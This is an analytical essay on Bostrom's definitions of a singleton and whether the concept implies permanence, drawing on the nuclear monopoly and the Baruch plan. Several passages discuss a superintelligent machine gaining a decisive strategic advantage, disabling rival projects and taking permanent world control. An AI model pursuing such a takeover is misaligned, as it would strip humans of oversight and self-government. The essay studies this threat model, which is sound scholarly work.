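# Bostrom's Definition of a Singleton and Whether It Implies Permanence

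## What a singleton is and how Bostrom defined it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the term into discussions of humanity's long-term future in the late 1990s. The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. A singleton could be a world government, a world dictatorship, a machine far more intelligent than any human, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, as long as no independent power could overrule or displace it.

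Today's world is multipolar rather than a singleton, since several independent powers share the highest level. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses the early nuclear age to show how a singleton might have formed. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. In theory, it could have threatened to destroy the industry behind any rival's nuclear program, and carried out the threat if necessary, which would have made the American government the agency at the top. Or it could have given up its monopoly in exchange for a strong international body, a United Nations without vetoes that held the only nuclear weapons and had the power to stop any country from building its own. The United States proposed a version of the second option, the Baruch plan, in 1946. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected it. The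 two possible singletons have very little in common except that nobody could have overruled either one.

It is unclear whether a singleton is permanent by definition, partly because Bostrom defined the term more than once and his definitions differ on the points that bear on permanence. The term is nonetheless easily taken to mean that once the world has a singleton, it will always have one.

### From a mailing list to a book

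Bostrom's barest definition of a singleton, a power that faces no external competition, is also an early one. It appears in *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (Bostrom, 1998), a mailing-list post from September 1998. He was correcting another list member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken the idea to imply a noncompetitive world. Bostrom replied that this could mislead, since a singleton could choose to let a "tooth-and-claw ecology" run inside itself.

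Two months later Bostrom (1998) told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition. His concept had more to do with global efficiency, for whatever purpose, than with unity of mind, which it did not imply. He suggested that a singleton could adopt the goal of letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. Peter McCluskey, another member, answered that "noncoercive world government" was an appropriate name for such a thing, and that the phrase probably sounded odd because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. His point was fair, and it also applies to the later definitions, because an agency that can stop every arms race must be able to override anyone who wants to arm, however little it interferes with everyone else.

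The two texts that people usually cite for the definition originated in the next few years. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that a draft of the paper circulated in May 2001, three years before it came out in a collection of essays. The text on his website is a later revision with references as recent as 2009, so its exact wording may postdate 2004. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes that short note as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002; a journal printed it in 2006. Both texts therefore originated at nearly the same time, so it would be a mistake to read the note as a considered correction of the paper. The 2014 book came about a decade later, when Bostrom's main subject had become machine superintelligence.

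### Three formulations

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom needed the concept of a singleton for one particular argument and defined it briefly as a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the top. The definition specifies how many powers are at the top and that the power must be independent, but not what that power can do. Later in the paper, Bostrom writes that "in order to be assured of stability" a singleton would have to lack external competitors and regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. On a natural reading, a singleton that failed to meet these conditions would still be a singleton, but its stability would not be assured.

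The 2005–06 note is fuller. After giving the one-agency definition, Bostrom lists two powers that the agency would have. It could "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy", where supremacy means that no other agency within reach can overrule or displace it. It could also exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power, called the threat-prevention condition here, is the part of the definition that sounds most like a guarantee of permanence. Bostrom opens the list with "Among its powers would be", so the two powers could be read either as requirements that a candidate has to meet or as a description of what any agency in that position would have anyway. He also does not claim that the list is complete.

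The note adds a spatial limit that the other two texts lack. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. "Highest level" therefore means the highest level within a region whose parts can affect one another. An Earth government that granted independence to a colony on Mars would stop being a singleton, even if nothing changed on Earth.

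The definition in Bostrom's 2014 book leaves out the two powers, along with any mention of taxation, territory or supremacy. Bostrom first repeats the basic idea, with "at the global level" in place of "at the highest level". A few pages later, he adds that the concept is abstract and that the defining characteristic of a singleton is the ability of some agency, whatever its form, to "solve all major global coordination problems". Elsewhere he describes a superintelligent singleton as an agent without significant intelligent rivals or opposition, which can therefore set global policy unilaterally. That is close to the 1998 mailing-list definition, but it rules out internal opposition as well as external competition.

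| | Bostrom, 2004 | Bostrom, 2005–06 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands at the top | One independent decision-making power | One decision-making agency | One decision-making agency, "at the global level" |
| Preventing threats to itself | Needed for assured stability; not in the definition | First listed power | Not in the definition |
| Control of taxation, territory and the like | Not in the definition; taxes appear only as a tool for steering evolution | Second listed power | Not in the definition |
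| Solving coordination problems | Taken for granted: every singleton can solve its internal ones | The "one essential property" of all singletons | The "defining characteristic" |
| Control over evolution | Main argument for having a singleton | One of four benefits; not a listed power | Not in the definition |

The last row concerns the central argument of the 2004 paper, that only a singleton could take control of the evolution of intelligent life. Bostrom does not list such control among the powers in the 2005–06 note. He mentions it there only as something a singleton could do and as a reason for wanting one.

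For most purposes the formulations pick out the same things, but an arrangement can satisfy one without satisfying another. Suppose a hundred independent states sign treaties that settle every major global problem, and the treaties hold because inspectors can detect any violation and no state wants to lose the benefits by cheating. That world can solve its coordination problems, so it seems to pass the 2014 test, at least if the system of treaties counts as an agency. But no state can overrule another, and nothing meets the threat-prevention condition.

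Bostrom has a partial reply in the 2014 book. He grants that detecting cheating is sometimes enough to support a deal, but not when a cheater would gain so large an advantage that it would no longer care how the other parties responded, as with treaties about the vital security of rival states. Those treaties need an enforcement agency with enough police or military strength to act against the signatories, and such an agency "would in effect need to constitute a singleton". If he is right, a world that can solve *all* its major coordination problems will contain something able to overrule everyone else, and the formulations will again describe the same thing. But this is an empirical claim about what treaties require and does not follow from the meaning of "singleton".

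### What counts as an agency

The strain on the word "agency" is mild at one end of Bostrom's range of examples and severe at the other.

In a world dictatorship, the simple case, the agency is the dictator and the apparatus that carries out the dictator's orders. In a democratic world republic, the agency is a set of institutions whose goals the inhabitants or their elected representatives can decide. Bostrom writes in the 2005–06 note that such a republic may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, much as a liberal state does now. It is a singleton because none of these agents shares the highest level of decision-making with it.

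A superintelligent machine counts as a singleton only if it is powerful enough that no other entity could threaten its existence or "thwart its plans". The machine itself is then the agency, and the people living under it might hardly notice it. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as a guarantee of security, and otherwise stays out of daily life. It might even use evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity of its society, if this served its goals. He warns against picturing every singleton as a large, rigid human bureaucracy that tends to micromanage. He also lists a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence, which then achieves world domination.

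The next two examples have no ruler or capital city. In the first, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom writes that these values, together with everyone who embraces them, would be an agency "in the broad sense intended here". In the second, he describes how a single moral code might spread across the world. Followers of the code must favor one another. Once enough agents follow it, and monitoring and enforcement are feasible enough, those still outside find it in their own interest to join, which could lead to universal adoption. The universal code would be a singleton only if it were prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior at the level of world society, which a rule against lying presumably would not be.

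Bostrom requires that the whole act in a coordinated way towards some goals, but not that it have a mind, a leader or an office. The short entry that Pablo created on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. The 2004 paper adds a stable alliance of leading powers to the list of possible singletons, and the 2014 book adds an alien overlord.

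The diffuse examples fit the coordination test better than they fit the two powers of 2005–06. It is hard to see who would levy a tax if the singleton consists of everybody's agreement. On a loose reading, perhaps it is enough that people with the same values would pay for common projects without a tax collector and would resist anyone who tried to overturn those values. But "preventing threats to its own supremacy" then means something quite different from what it means for a dictator with a secret police, and any argument from the threat-prevention condition to permanence has to work for both cases.

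### Why so broad a concept

The term "singleton" covers both a tyranny and a shared morality. Bostrom says in the note that such a broad term is useful because intelligent species that can solve global coordination problems may, in the long run, develop very differently from species that cannot. If so, this ability deserves its own name, whatever form of government provides it.

A coordination problem, in this context, is a situation in which the parties could all do better by acting jointly but fail to do so. In the 2014 book, Bostrom gives the example of two nuclear rivals who would each be better off if both gave up their bombs, but who each fear that the other will keep a secret stock. Inspectors could help, but they cost money, may steal military or commercial secrets, and may miss things. The rivals would also need a way to deal with a cheater who gets caught. Even when cheating is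 not the obstacle, the parties may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. If two people can make a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, neither gets anything. Bostrom thinks that such difficulties with monitoring, enforcement and bargaining help explain why wars, overfishing, trade barriers and air pollution persist, although better coordination would benefit many. An agency that can inspect everyone, enforce its decisions and impose a division when the parties fail to agree faces these obstacles only in its internal affairs, if at all.

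In the 2005–06 note, Bostrom names four such problems that he thinks may be especially important for the future of humanity. One is the arms race, which is costly even if no war follows and might end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Another is a race to colonize space. The economist Robin Hanson had built a model in which, without a singleton, competing colonists use up the resources of the universe as they race to get ahead of one another. The fourth on Bostrom's list is the undesirable evolutionary pathway, where competition gradually favors beings that lack what we value. A singleton could change the fitness function, the rule that determines which types of agent multiply or decline in an environment.

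The remaining problem is extreme inequality. Bostrom is thinking of a state, an elite or an individual that gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. He points out that the winner might form a singleton. A singleton could therefore solve this problem or be a form it takes, and it solves the problem only if people set it up before anyone gains that advantage, when they can still agree on a fairer distribution.

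None of this makes a singleton good by definition. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and his chief worry about bad ones bears directly on whether they could last. When a single country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their technology or simply show its people that things could be otherwise. A bad singleton has no other countries around it. Those correctives all come from outside, and they would be gone. (He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies and regions alive within itself to reduce the danger.)

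### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom gives this name to the prediction that intelligent life from Earth will sooner or later organize itself into a singleton. In the note, he calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis is "more likely true than not", though he gives no specific probability.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect a singleton. One is the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international bodies, which he extrapolates to a singleton. Another is technology. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence might all make a singleton easier to create, although he notes that widespread cryptography might make some types harder, especially those that rely on strong central control. A single group might also pull far ahead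 through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology and stop everyone else from catching up. In the 2014 book he calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one sufficient for complete world domination. Finally, people might come to want a singleton as coordination problems become more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after world wars.

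The extrapolation seems the weakest of these. A trend towards larger political units is some evidence that the largest possible unit will one day exist, but every earlier step took place among competitors, and a world with one power at the top would be the first without any. In 2014 Bostrom still described the movement towards larger scales of integration as an apparent long-term trend, but he allowed that it might never reach its end. If several superintelligent powers emerge together, he wrote, a treaty might produce a singleton almost immediately, a coalition might win a war and form one, or the conflict might go on without end and a singleton may never form.

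As Bostrom words it, the hypothesis is only about whether a singleton will form. It would have come true even if Earth's descendants established one in the year 3000 and it broke up a century later. He discusses how long a singleton would last separately, at the end of the note, where he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". He says this could happen if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent internal challenges from emerging.

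### Three questions about permanence

Bostrom uses the language of permanence in all three texts, but not always about the same danger. His remark about perpetual stability concerns challenges from within. In the 2014 book, he writes that a leading project might turn its lead into "permanent control" by disabling competing projects, which are outside challengers. In the 2004 paper, he fears that an oppressive regime could become "global and permanent", chiefly because of what that would mean for the people living under it. None of these remarks deals with a singleton that decides to stop being one.

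It helps to ask separately who might bring a singleton to an end.

By definition, a singleton has no independent equals within reach, so it starts with no outside rivals. Some might still appear later, if a colony breaks away or a civilization arrives from elsewhere. In practice, whether outsiders can end a singleton depends on whether it can prevent such rivals from appearing or defeat them if they do.

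One question is whether a singleton's subjects can end it against its will, whether by revolution, secession, sabotage or the slow defection of the officials or soldiers it depends on. A singleton that is safe from every outsider could still be vulnerable to its subjects, and a contented and loyal world republic might still fall to a fleet from another star.

A singleton may be able to end itself. A world parliament might vote to return its powers to the nations, and a machine might shut itself down or split itself into rivals. The ability to prevent threats does not obviously rule this out, since an agency that can defend its position may also be able to give it up. Whether it would ever choose to do so is a separate question.

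How much the last two questions differ depends on the type of singleton. They are clearly distinct for a superintelligent machine, because the machine that decides is separate from the people who live under it. They are closer in a democratic world republic, where citizens who vote to dissolve it act through its own procedures, unlike citizens who storm the parliament. If the singleton consists only of a moral code and the people who hold it, the questions may not differ at all. If everyone gradually stops believing in the code, one can say equally well that the subjects ended the singleton or that it ended itself.

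Calling something "irreversible" therefore requires saying for whom. If no human or outside power could ever switch a machine off, but the machine could still switch itself off, it would be irreversible for its subjects and for outsiders, but not for itself.

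## The power to prevent threats, and whether it implies permanence

Whether the ability to prevent any threat makes a singleton permanent by definition depends on which threats Bostrom meant, and he does not specify. He could mean the threats a singleton faces at a given moment, or every threat that will ever arise. A singleton could easily be able to prevent the first kind but not the second. For example, the lord of a strong castle in 1300 could perhaps have held off every nearby army, but his walls could not have withstood the cannon of 150 years later.

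### Two readings of the condition

Let T(t) be the set of threats to an agency at time t, and let P(t) be the set of threats it can prevent at that time. A threat is anything that would end the agency's existence or supremacy if nobody stopped it, such as a rebel army, a plot among the generals or a rival's weapons program. Let t₀ be the time in question.

On the momentary reading, the agency can prevent the threats that exist at t₀:

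T(t₀) ⊆ P(t₀)

(The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.) On the standing reading, the agency can prevent every threat that will ever arise, for as long as it chooses to:

For every t ≥ t₀: if the agency has tried to keep its position from t₀ until t, then T(t) ⊆ P(t)

The "if" clause is there because an agency can lose abilities it doesn't maintain. Without the clause, an agency would have to remain able to defeat every threat even after disbanding its own police, which no agency could do.

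An agency can satisfy either formula in two ways. It can keep threats from arising, which keeps T small, or defeat them once they arise, which takes a large P. The superintelligent machine in Bostrom's list of examples is at one extreme. No other entity could threaten it, so its T is empty, and an empty set is a subset of every set. A dictator with many enemies and a good secret police is closer to the other extreme. Both formulas cover only actual threats. No agency could prevent every imaginable threat, so requiring that would rule out all singletons.

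It is less clear when a threat begins. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but it was working on one. If that work counts as a threat, then even the momentary reading covers dangers a few years away. Every future threat has some cause in the present, though, and a child now in primary school might lead a revolution in forty years. If having a present cause is enough to put a threat in T(t₀), then T(t₀) includes nearly everything, and the momentary reading becomes the standing one. A sensible limit is to count a threat once somebody is pursuing it, or once a natural process that would bring it about is under way, such as an asteroid on course for Earth. This limit excludes the threats nobody has thought of yet, which matter most for permanence.

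### Why the momentary reading implies no permanence

Suppose that a world government faces two threats at t₀, a separatist army and a plot in the palace guard, and can stop both, so it meets the momentary reading. Ten years later, chemists develop a weapon against which the government has no defense, and T now has a member that P lacks. Or suppose that no new threat appears, but the government has let its network of informants decay and can no longer detect plots in the guard. P has then lost a member that T still has. The government may fall in either case, and the formula T(t₀) ⊆ P(t₀) excludes neither because it applies only to t₀.

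On the momentary reading, an agency can be a singleton today and lose its power next week. Its position would be permanent only if it never faced a threat it could not handle and never lost an ability it needed. Whether those conditions hold depends on technology, loyalty and maintenance, and the answer could differ from one singleton to another.

On the momentary reading, the government stops being a singleton when the chemists finish their weapon, even if they never use it and nobody else knows about it. If the government later finds a defense, it becomes a singleton again. This is odd, but relative strength usually works this way. For example, a country can lose its military superiority years before a war reveals the loss.

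### What the standing reading implies

The standing reading gives a stronger result, though still not permanence. It runs as follows.

1. Suppose that an agency meets the standing reading from t₀ and has been trying to keep its position ever since.
2. Suppose that somebody nevertheless removes it at a later time t₁.
3. Then some threat in T(t₁) succeeded.
4. By the standing reading, everything in T(t₁) is also in P(t₁), so the agency was able to prevent that threat.
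5. The threat therefore succeeded only because the agency did not use its ability.

Nobody can remove such a singleton, then, unless it lets them. It could let them without consenting, by failing to use its power to stop them, like a guard who falls asleep.

On the standing reading, the agency would prevent threats if it tried, but it might not keep trying. Permanence follows only if we also assume that the agency always wants to stay in power and never makes a mistake. A singleton could therefore end in several ways.

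The agency may choose to end. It might seem that such a choice is itself an internal threat, which the agency would have to be able to prevent. But suppose that a world parliament debates a motion to dissolve itself. If the motion is a threat, the parliament can prevent it by voting no, so it meets the condition. The condition does not require it to vote no. (Whether a singleton could tie its own hands in advance, in either direction, is a different matter.)

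The agency may also fail to use an ability that it has. Bostrom's 2014 book discusses how this happens to governments, while considering whether states would notice that someone was close to building a superintelligent machine. He thinks a total intelligence failure is possible, and that political leaders might not listen even if their intelligence agencies got it right. It took a chain of physicists, ending with Einstein's signature on a letter, to get President Roosevelt to look into the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt doubted that it would work or matter much even when the project had reached full scale. A world government could similarly have the means to crush a rebellion but not believe reports of one.

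The broader the definition of "ability", the fewer failures of this kind the standing reading permits. If being able to prevent a threat includes noticing it in time and judging it correctly, then a government that ignored the reports was not able to prevent the rebellion. Under a broad enough definition, a singleton could not fail in this way, but then only an agency that never makes a serious mistake could qualify as one. Of Bostrom's examples, only the superintelligent machine looks like a candidate.

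The agency's aims might also change, unlike those of the parliament that dissolves itself because its founders meant it to last only through a dangerous period. For example, the ninth ruler of a hereditary world monarchy might come to believe in national independence and break up the realm. This would have horrified the founder, but nobody would have defeated the monarchy. In a democratic world republic, the aims might change at every election.

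The word "singleton" can refer to a world order or to the agency at the top of it. Bostrom first applies it to a world order, but the powers he then describes belong to the agency. If the head of the secret police shoots the dictator and takes over, the old agency has failed to prevent a threat to its own existence, but the world still has a single agency at the highest level. "Singletons are permanent" could therefore mean that the same agency rules forever or only that some single agency always does. Because the threat-prevention condition applies to the agency, a world could remain a singleton for ten thousand years, through a hundred coups, even if none of its rulers met that condition on the standing reading.

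### New powers within reach

A singleton can also end because the region the definition covers has grown. Bostrom describes that region both as what is "within reach" and as what is in causal contact, but the two can differ. A colony at the nearest star beyond the Sun would be in causal contact with Earth, since a signal takes a little over four years to get there. But it would not be within reach in any practical sense if neither side could send a fleet to the other. Bostrom does not say in the note how to classify such a case. "Within reach" seems the better test, because the condition is meant to exclude powers that could interfere with one another.

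On that test, the boundary moves as technology improves. An Earth government might be a singleton in 2200 and stop being one in 2900, without having done anything differently, because a civilization it had never heard of had learned to build faster ships.

If the newcomers are hostile and stronger, the Earth government cannot stop them, so on the standing reading it was never a singleton. Suppose instead that the newcomers are peaceful and equally strong, and that defense between the stars is so much easier than attack that neither civilization could ever conquer or overrule the other. Each can then permanently prevent any threat to its existence, and each keeps its supremacy in the sense that no other agency within reach can overrule or displace it. Both therefore meet the threat-prevention condition permanently. But the region now has two independent agencies at the highest level, so neither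 world order is a singleton any longer. An agency can therefore keep the power to prevent threats permanently without remaining at the top of a singleton.

One could avoid this by defining "supremacy" more strongly, so that a supreme agency must rank above every other agency within reach. The arrival of an equal would then be a threat in itself, so the singleton would have to be able to keep equals out of its region. This would be a demanding requirement, because a government's region may expand without its doing anything.

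A singleton might even split into several without being defeated, by successfully expanding through space. In the 2014 book, Bostrom describes a superintelligent agent that sends out self-copying probes to settle as much of the universe as it can reach. Once they have finished, the great distances and the accelerating expansion of the universe prevent the remote parts from communicating. By the rule in the 2005–06 note, parts that are out of causal contact would be separate singletons. They would all have the original agent's values, but no single agency would decide for them all any longer.

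### Regimes that fall

The standing reading faces a more basic objection. Suppose that a world government takes power in 2100 and loses it to a rebellion in 2300, after doing everything it could to survive. On the standing reading, the government did not meet the condition even in 2100, because it could not prevent the rebellion of 2300. It was therefore never a singleton, even though nobody on Earth could successfully disobey it for two centuries. The same goes for any regime that somebody overthrows by force, so the claim that no one ever overthrows a singleton becomes trivially true.

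The standing reading groups the wrong worlds together. The word "singleton" was meant to pick out worlds that can solve their coordination problems, and a government that ended all wars and arms races for two hundred years plainly could solve them. The standing reading would still class that government's world with today's, because of something that happened at the end. This reading also means that only the future can show whether a regime qualified, but that does not by itself rule the reading out. Engineers call a bridge able to stand for a century, although people can confirm this only after a century.

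A defender of the standing reading can answer that this takes "ability" too strictly. Philosophers who write about ability commonly accept that a person can have an ability and still occasionally fail. A surgeon who fails at one appendix removal in a thousand is still able to remove an appendix. Likewise, the government of 2100 may have been able to prevent threats for its whole existence even though it failed once.

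A case from Bostrom's 2014 book fits this well, though he uses it to show how slowly technology used to spread. China kept a monopoly on silk production for over two thousand years. Revealing the techniques or taking silkworms or their eggs abroad was punishable by death. Around AD 300, by his account, a Japanese expedition captured some eggs and four young Chinese girls, whom it forced to explain the craft. China was able to keep the secret for two millennia, and its eventual failure doesn't seem to change that.

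This reply keeps the idea that a fallen regime could have been a singleton, but only by giving up the strong result about consent. Unlike a surgeon, who can lose one patient and carry on, a regime may not survive its first failure. An agency could therefore be extremely good at preventing threats and still be almost certain to fall eventually. Suppose that a singleton has a 99% chance of defeating each serious threat, and that the threats are independent. The chance that it is still in power is about one half after 69 threats and under 1% after 500.

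If a singleton's ability to prevent threats must be infallible, nobody can overthrow the singleton against its will, but no one could ever tell that a given regime was a singleton, and perhaps none would be. If the ability only has to be reliable, we could recognize singletons, but they could fall. A compromise is to require that a singleton be able to prevent all threats for some long but finite period, such as a century. That would exclude a regime whose rivals are obviously about to catch up, but include one that fell after two hundred years. This may be close to what many people mean by the word, but it doesn't imply that a singleton is permanent.

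### Decisive strategic advantage

The question of permanence also arises for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that is large enough for world domination and might produce a singleton. Bostrom introduces the idea in the 2014 book when he asks whether one project to build superintelligent machines might get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future.

Bostrom's worked example shows how a modest lead could become decisive. Two projects each need a year to go from a machine of human ability to one that is far superior. For the first nine months, most of the progress comes from human engineers and other outside help. Then the machine reaches what he calls the crossover, where it starts to contribute most of the improvement itself, and the rest takes only three months. One project starts six months before the other. It finishes at month twelve, so it has a superintelligent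 machine for three months before its rival reaches even the crossover at month fifteen.

A leader with such an advantage could dominate the world, but it is not a singleton until it does so, and Bostrom treats it as an open question whether it would. He gives several reasons why people might hold back. They value additional resources less as they acquire more, so they are unlikely to risk everything for a chance to control the whole world. They may follow moral rules that forbid a takeover, or doubt that it would turn out as planned. A takeover might also kill too many people and cost too much money.

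People who could seize power together also have to worry about one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can shut out the rest, Bostrom asks, what will stop thirty-five of the sixty from then shutting out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five from shutting out the last fifteen? Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. He expects most of these restraints to be weaker for a superintelligent machine, which might have no internal factions and might want resources without limit. Such a machine would therefore be more likely to use its advantage, though having the advantage is not the same as using it.

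A leader that could disable every rival but has not done so can prevent every threat that exists at the time, so it meets the momentary reading of the threat-prevention condition. But its rivals still govern themselves, so the world is still multipolar and lacks the single agency at the highest level, which is the most basic part of Bostrom's definition. The ability to prevent threats is therefore not enough to make a singleton, even for a moment. A singleton also does not require that anyone ever held a decisive advantage, since a shared moral code could spread, or states could merge by agreement, without one.

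The advantage itself can also be temporary. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as decisive depends on the situation, so a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. It adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, perhaps "unassailability by existing or future attacks". That phrase combines safety from present attacks with safety from future ones, which the two readings keep separate. A decisive advantage need not last if world domination only means overpowering everyone who exists now. But if it also means being safe from all future attacks, very few leads in history could have been decisive.

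### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a real test case is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted about 49 months. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to achieve one, during the monopoly and for some time afterwards.

Others disagree about whether the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of this chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), JoshuaFox thought it could have done so by dropping them on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered in 1941–42 from losing a huge territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing, that the bombers might not have got through, and that the loss of a few cities might only have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.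 A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on a related forum, agreed with JoshuaFox, suggesting that the Americans could probably have stopped the Soviet program but did not push their advantage, though the commenter asked to hear from someone who knows the history better. Lumifer's objection seems the strongest of these arguments, because the first atomic bombs were few and only aircraft could deliver them.

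Suppose the optimists are right that the United States of 1946 could have prevented every threat to its position, including the Soviet bomb. It was still not a singleton, because it left the Soviet Union to run its own affairs. On the standing reading, an agency has the ability to prevent a threat if it would succeed were it to try. The Americans did not try to keep their nuclear monopoly by force, so the Soviet test of 1949 does not show whether they could have.

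Even a determined United States might have acted too late to prevent the Soviet bomb, whatever the size of its own arsenal, because it learned of the bomb only after the Soviets had tested it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that British and American weather aircraft carrying special paper filters picked up radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Some senior officials still did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American nuclear monopoly was over until others showed them further intelligence.

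Suppose the Americans had taken the hard line and launched or threatened a first strike, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated. According to the blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, both sides knew there was little time to act, because the Soviet program was already under way with the help of data from spies. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post that compares superintelligence to the bomb, says the Americans could either strike and win automatically or give up their advantage and have the Cold War.

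"Automatically" is too strong. A successful strike would have removed the threats of 1947, but to keep its position, the United States would have had to find and stop every later weapons program, in every country, for as long as people remembered that atomic bombs were possible. If it had done so until 1975, when a program it had missed produced enough weapons to defy it, the world would have been a singleton for about 28 years on the momentary reading. On the strict standing reading, it would never have been one, even though no government could have refused an American order in all that time. The momentary reading describes this case more naturally.

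The cooperative option shows that a singleton could also have ended without a contest. Under the Baruch plan, an international agency within the United Nations would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and all nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have had to give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. If they had kept them, a great power could have broken the agreement and then blocked its own punishment, so the agency would not have been supreme over that power.

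The actual plan may not have gone far enough to create a singleton. It removed the veto only for nuclear matters, whereas Bostrom's example was a United Nations with no vetoes. Suppose the great powers had accepted this stronger arrangement in 1946, then dissolved it by a general vote in 1990 and taken back their independence. On the momentary reading, the arrangement would have been a singleton for those 44 years. The same is true on the standing reading, provided the agency could have beaten every threat it faced had it wanted to, because dissolution by its own procedures is not a defeat. If a member had instead secretly built bombs, perhaps only because it feared that another member was doing so, and had used them to break free, the two readings would give different answers, as they do for the first strike.

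### Permanence in Bostrom's own words

Bostrom's remark that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" is the strongest textual evidence that permanence is a separate matter. If a singleton could by definition prevent every threat that would ever arise, it would be odd to say only that it might be stable. The stability he describes would depend on better security technology, not on the singleton's will, so it is hard to read "might" as merely leaving room for a singleton that decides to step down. On the standing reading, any singleton could already deal with internal challenges without waiting for that technology.

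The 2014 book has a less familiar passage that supports the same conclusion. Bostrom considers a "wise" singleton, one that is patient and careful about risks to its survival, and asks how capable it would have to be to go on and settle a large part of the universe. By "singleton" he means here a political structure that is sufficiently coordinated internally and has no external opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for the same reading group, paraphrases the term in much the same way, and neither version mentions duration. Below a certain level of capability, Bostrom writes, such a singleton might be unlucky and go extinct. It could then have been a singleton and still have met a threat to its existence that it was unable to prevent. (The standing reading survives this passage only if natural disasters do not count as threats, and nothing in the note suggests that they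 don't.)

Bostrom's phrase "permanent singleton", also from 2014, is weaker evidence than it seems that a singleton need not be permanent. The adjective would be unnecessary if all singletons were permanent, but people do use unnecessary adjectives, as in "free gift". Bostrom is writing about turning a temporary strategic advantage into a permanent singleton, and he may have added "permanent" only to balance "temporary".

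The main evidence that the definition implies permanence is the "permanent control" that the leader in the example with the two projects could gain by disabling its competitors and establishing a singleton. The phrase suggests that establishing a singleton makes the control permanent. But it could also be a prediction about one kind of singleton, run by a superintelligent machine whose only rivals have just lost their projects. Such a singleton might well be permanent for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the word. The next sentence of the book favors this interpretation. In it, Bostrom gives the ability to solve coordination problems as the defining characteristic of a singleton and doesn't mention permanence, though this was the obvious place to do so if he thought it was part of the definition.

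Readers tend to conflate the power to prevent threats with permanence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, for instance, describes the 2005–06 note as an article about the possibility of a "permanent world government" enabled by AI. The note raises the possibility of perpetual stability in two sentences at the end, but most of it is about what a singleton is and whether one would be good.

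The momentary reading fits these passages better than the standing reading. The words "any threats" in the note could support either, and Bostrom may never have had to choose between them, since he was most interested in singletons he expected to last.

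## Control over its own evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argues that natural selection might gradually eliminate conscious and happy beings, and that only a singleton could prevent this. The danger would return whenever the singleton stopped working against it, so a singleton might have to last a very long time to be of much use. This does not imply that it could last that long.

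Bostrom disputes the confident belief that evolution will turn out well because it has done so until now, but he does not predict that it will turn out badly. If life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it emerged, before anyone there could wonder about its origin, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken record of progress, as we do. And even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, more complexity might not keep bringing more of what people value.

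### The two scenarios

Bostrom's first scenario starts with uploads, human minds copied into computers, some of which make many copies of themselves. Later, engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic or one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then buy arithmetic from a specialist firm instead of keeping the ability, and can eventually hire another module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that keep their whole minds are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a very rich and intelligent economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom objects to the absence of anyone to benefit from the wealth, not to minds being made of silicon. He admits that modules might work well only when tailored to one another, in which case minds like ours could remain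 the most efficient kind.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose humor, love, art, sport and most other things that make life worth living, because endless dull work pays better.

These outcomes seem remote partly because people today don't try to maximize their number of descendants. If they did, Bostrom points out, men would queue to donate to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow, which has allowed the economy to grow faster than the population. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult, so the number of uploads might double in days. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall towards subsistence, and few uploads could afford leisure.

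Bostrom is skeptical that art and play would survive the way the peacock's tail did, as a means of showing off. Much animal display exists to attract mates, whom uploads would not need, and an auditor could check an upload's abilities with less effort than the upload would need to demonstrate them in a poem. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

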